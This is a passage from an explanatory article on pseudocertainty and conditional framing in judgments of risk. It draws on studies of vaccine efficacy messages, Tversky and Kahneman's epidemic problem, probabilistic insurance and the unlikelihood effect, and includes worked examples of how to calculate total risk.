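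Research on the simpler certainty effect also gives little reason to expect numeracy to protect people. A 2023 study of 409 people, *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, found that the average preference for the less likely option fell from 3.94 to 3.05 when the alternative was certain. Greater numeracy did not reliably reduce this effect. Among people who did not much enjoy effortful thought, the more numerate showed a larger effect, although this pattern was only just statistically significant and explained about 1% of the variation.

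If people go wrong because they never multiply the two percentages, giving them the result should help. In their second study, Silverstein and colleagues recruited 435 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some saw only the two percentages. Others were also told that the vaccine's net efficacy, its overall effectiveness given both percentages, was 70% against all virus strains.

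The researchers expected the sentence to help everyone, but it reduced the effect mainly among more numerate people, who could most easily have worked out the figure themselves. Perhaps they could multiply but did not think to do so until they saw the answer, whereas less numerate people saw the answer and still gave more weight to the impressive 100%. Supplying the right number seems to be of limited use to people who do not readily use numbers.

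The third study used pictographs, charts that represent quantities with small icons. Its 285 participants were again college students, and the vaccines had a net efficacy of either 70% or 55%. Pictographs reduced the effect regardless of participants' numeracy. They may work better because they show the people the vaccine doesn't protect, so readers don't have to remember to include them. But no study compared the two remedies directly. One study used online workers and the other used students, so some of the difference in results could come from the samples.

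### Vaccine messages during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted many studies of how to describe vaccines, but most tested other contrasts. A 2022 systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, found limited and mixed evidence on framing. In one experiment, people were more willing to accept less effective vaccines described as "95% safe" than ones described as "5% unsafe". In another, giving a vaccine's effectiveness as a percentage rather than a frequency made no difference. Neither experiment compared full protection against part of a disease with partial protection against all of it.

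The most similar study is an Italian one from May 2021. In *Framing Effects on Willingness and Perceptions towards COVID-19 Vaccination among University Students*, Cesareo, Tagliabue and colleagues (2023) showed 109 students figures for two unnamed vaccines. Both cut the chance of hospitalisation by 100%, while one cut the chance of infection by 94% and the other by 66%. Every student saw all of these figures, but the researchers varied which ones they printed twice as large inside a green syringe. Students were more willing to be vaccinated when the hospitalisation figures were enlarged.

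An attraction to 100% would produce this result, and so would pseudocertainty if the students thought of infection as a first stage and hospitalisation as a second. But most people also care more about staying out of hospital than about avoiding a mild infection, so drawing attention to hospitalisation could have made the vaccines more appealing even if the figure had been 90%.

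## Judging risks that are stated conditionally

People can judge dangers, as well as benefits, as if an uncertain condition had already been met. In Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, there is a 10% chance that a deadly virus is present. If it is, one programme would lead to "a sure loss of 75 lives" and the other to an "80% chance to lose 100 lives". Otherwise, nobody would die under either programme.

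The overall choice is between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. When Tversky and Kahneman stated the odds that way, most people preferred the 10% chance of losing 75. When they stated the risk of the virus separately, people chose as they did when the danger was certain, and most preferred to risk losing 100. They did not publish percentages for these problems, so the size of the shift is unknown.

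The gamble avoids a loss that seems certain, but it leads to more deaths on average, 80 instead of 75 if the dangerous virus is present, or 8 instead of 7.5 overall. Someone could accept the extra deaths for a better chance that nobody dies, but they would have the same reason to accept them when they see the overall odds.

### Insurance that covers some causes of loss

An insurance policy that covers fire but not flood has a similar structure, with the cause of the damage as the first stage. A homeowner can think of it as full protection against fire or as a reduction in the overall chance of losing property. Tversky and Kahneman expected the first description to be more appealing, but their evidence came from the vaccine experiment, not from insurance.

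They also argued that all insurance reduces risk without eliminating it, because no policy covers everything that can go wrong. The sense of security people get when a policy fully covers one named harm is, in their words, "an illusion of conditional framing". They suggested that people buy insurance partly as protection against worry. Peace of mind is a real benefit, but a house insured only against fire is still not covered for flood damage.

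Probabilistic insurance explicitly states a chance that the policy will not pay even if the insured event happens. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the idea in 1979 with a policy that halved the chance of a loss, which people valued at less than half the price of full cover. In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Wakker, Thaler and Tversky studied a much smaller chance of non-payment. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of a fire each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full fire insurance, but only $500 if there was a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay the claim. The same 1% chance reduced what people would pay by 30% in a similar survey about car insurance and by 25% in one about foreign investments.

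Expected utility theory predicts a premium reduction of only about 1%. The gap in coverage adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of an uninsured fire each year, which is worth about $7 off the premium under a typical utility function. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 such functions, some representing extreme risk aversion, and the largest reduction was 1.4%.

Prospect theory comes closer, but the prediction depends on whether people evaluate the two stages separately or multiply their probabilities:

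| Method of valuing the policy with a 1% gap | Most a person would pay |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | $693 |
| Decision weights, one stage at a time | about $650 |
| Decision weights, with the probabilities multiplied | about $540 |
| Students' median answer | $500 |

If the students had imagined that the fire had already happened, they would have faced a 1% chance of not being paid and should have wanted about 7% off the premium. They wanted four times as much, which fits better with multiplying the probabilities of the two stages. A two-stage description therefore does not always lead people to ignore the first stage. This does not contradict the 1981 account, under which people evaluate options conditionally only when every option has the same outcome if the condition fails. Here the outcomes differ even without a fire, because the options have different premiums.

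The surveys were hypothetical, and people might distrust an insurer that rejects claims by lottery. But dislike of the number 99% alone does not explain their answers. In another survey, 57 business students valued a policy that paid 99% of every claim at 95% of the price of full cover, but valued one with a 99% chance of paying the whole claim at only 50% of that price.

Ordinary insurance may also fail to pay, since policies often exclude losses from war or the customer's own negligence, and insurers can go bankrupt. Because sellers rarely mention this risk, Wakker and colleagues described insurance marketing as creating something close to pseudocertainty.

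### Turning conditional risks into a total

To compare measures that work under different conditions, a person needs the total risk. Write C for the condition and P(harm|C) for the probability of harm if C holds. Then

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm|C) + P(not C) × P(harm|not C).

Suppose a cyclist has a 30% chance of moving to the city next year. The chance that someone steals the bicycle is 20% if the cyclist moves and 5% otherwise. The total risk is

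.3 × .20 + .7 × .05 = .06 + .035 = .095.

The cyclist can either reserve a locker in the city, which gives complete protection there and none elsewhere, or buy a better lock, which cuts the risk by 70% everywhere.

| Protection | Risk in the city | Risk elsewhere | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .20 | .05 | .095 |
| Locker | 0 | .05 | .035 |
| Better lock | .06 | .015 | .0285 |

The lock is better, although its 70% reduction sounds weaker than the locker's complete protection in the city. Someone who thinks only about the city would compare a risk of zero with one of .06 and choose the locker. The locker removes .06 of a total risk of .095, or about 63%, so any lock that cuts the risk everywhere by more than that is better.

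### When it is safe to ignore the condition

The cyclist can't ignore the chance of staying put, because the lock helps there and the locker doesn't. Conditional evaluation is sound when the options differ only if the condition holds. Suppose options A and B both lead to an outcome with utility u₀ if C fails. Their expected utilities are

EU(A) = P(C) × EU(A|C) + P(not C) × u₀

EU(B) = P(C) × EU(B|C) + P(not C) × u₀.

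Subtracting the second line from the first gives

EU(A) − EU(B) = P(C) × [EU(A|C) − EU(B|C)].

The shared part cancels, so if C is possible, the option that is better when C holds is also better overall. This is the rule of cancellation, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. A person who maximises expected utility can therefore ignore the harmless viruses in the epidemic problem.

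The calculation assumes that the choice does not affect the probability of C. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pipe bursts and, if it does, an 80% chance that the water ruins the floor. Insulation would halve the chance of a burst, leaving a 4% risk of a ruined floor (.05 × .80). A leak alarm would cut the chance of damage after a burst to 60%, leaving a 6% risk (.10 × .60). Insulation is better, but it looks useless to someone who starts by imagining that the pipe has burst.

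Conditional evaluation also exaggerates how much better one option is, because the true difference is the conditional difference multiplied by P(C). This matters when people must pay whether or not the condition holds. Suppose someone can pay $10 now for a $30 saving that is certain if a first stage succeeds, and that stage has a 25% chance of success. Someone who ignores the first stage sees a profit of $20. The expected saving is .25 × $30 = $7.50, so the offer loses $2.50 on average. If the $10 were due only after the first stage succeeded, the offer would gain .25 × $20 = $5 on average.

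Even when the shortcut is sound, people cannot use it to decide which of two conflicting preferences to give up, as Tversky and Kahneman admitted for Problems 6 and 7. They contrasted those problems with one in which people made two choices at once. In that problem, 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When another group saw the combined amounts, all 86 people chose the second pair, which is $10 better whatever happens, whereas neither prize in the two-stage gamble has such a clear advantage.

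Some philosophers argue that switching between the prizes is irrational. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, defends the principle that someone who prefers one option to another should not reverse that preference when both become less likely to be available by the same proportion. Choosing the $30 in Problem 5 and the $45 in Problem 7 violates this principle. Gustafsson argues that people who violate it would have to act against their own preferences in some sequence of choices. His argument assumes that people always follow the plan they prefer from the point they have reached, and someone who believes in sticking to earlier plans could reject that assumption. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show which prize to choose.

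### Mistaken beliefs about the total

A person can know that the $30 option in Problem 6 has only a 25% chance of paying out and still find it unusually attractive. Pseudocertainty is therefore an inconsistency in choice that, unlike some other errors, does not require a false belief about the overall odds.

One mistake is to treat the most likely possibility as certain. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people acknowledged that a less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making further predictions. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017), people predicted US share prices when a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. They predicted an average gain of 0.33% when the market was unlikely to rise in either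 case, 3.57% when a rise was likely in the 70% case, and 0.37% when a rise was likely only in the 30% case. Properly weighting both cases would have made the last prediction 1.75%.

In effect, these people left out the second term of the formula for total risk. Some may have been predicting the most likely price rather than an average. But Johnson and Hill found the same pattern when people estimated the probability that the price would rise, and that estimate should have included both cases. In the epidemic problem, by contrast, people ignored the more likely possibility, a harmless virus, because it made no difference to the choice.

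Another error occurs when people see a separate probability for each way something could happen. In 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor reported that people then judge the outcome less likely, and they called this the unlikelihood effect. In one of their 13 experiments, people read that there was a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite. Those who saw this chance divided among seven kinds of flea rated infection as less likely than those who saw it attributed to one kind. Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that the small numbers prompt people to think of the outcome as unlikely.

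Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, argue that some people misread the figures. They reanalysed the original data and found that most people answered near the correct total, but a small group gave very low answers. People might average the seven chances instead of adding them, or read "8%" as 8% of the 58%, as if the kind of flea were a second stage. In a new experiment with 200 people, those who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no unlikelihood effect.

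Helping people understand the figures also reduced the effect. Ingendahl and colleagues ran three further experiments with about 400 people each. The effect was 0.70 standard deviations with the original wording and 0.23 with a pie chart, and it disappeared when people first solved a similar sum. Each experiment tested only one of these versions, so differences between the samples could have contributed to the reduction.

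Misreading probably does not explain everything. Ingendahl and colleagues described an allergic reaction with just two causes, which had chances of 46% and 40%. People who had practised a similar sum still rated the reaction as less likely than people who saw a single 86% chance. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 without practice. Better arithmetic would not necessarily remove pseudocertainty, since telling people a vaccine's overall effectiveness helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

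Conditional wording can also affect how researchers measure beliefs about risk. Researchers often ask people to estimate their risk of a disease "if not vaccinated", because people who expect to be vaccinated might otherwise report a low risk. *Eliciting Risk Perceptions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 750 Americans read about an unfamiliar fungal disease. People's risk estimates were more closely related to their vaccination decisions when they answered the conditional question after deciding than when they estimated the risk before learning that a vaccine existed. The researchers concluded that conditional questions can exaggerate the influence of perceived risk on decisions, but not necessarily by enough to justify abandoning such questions.
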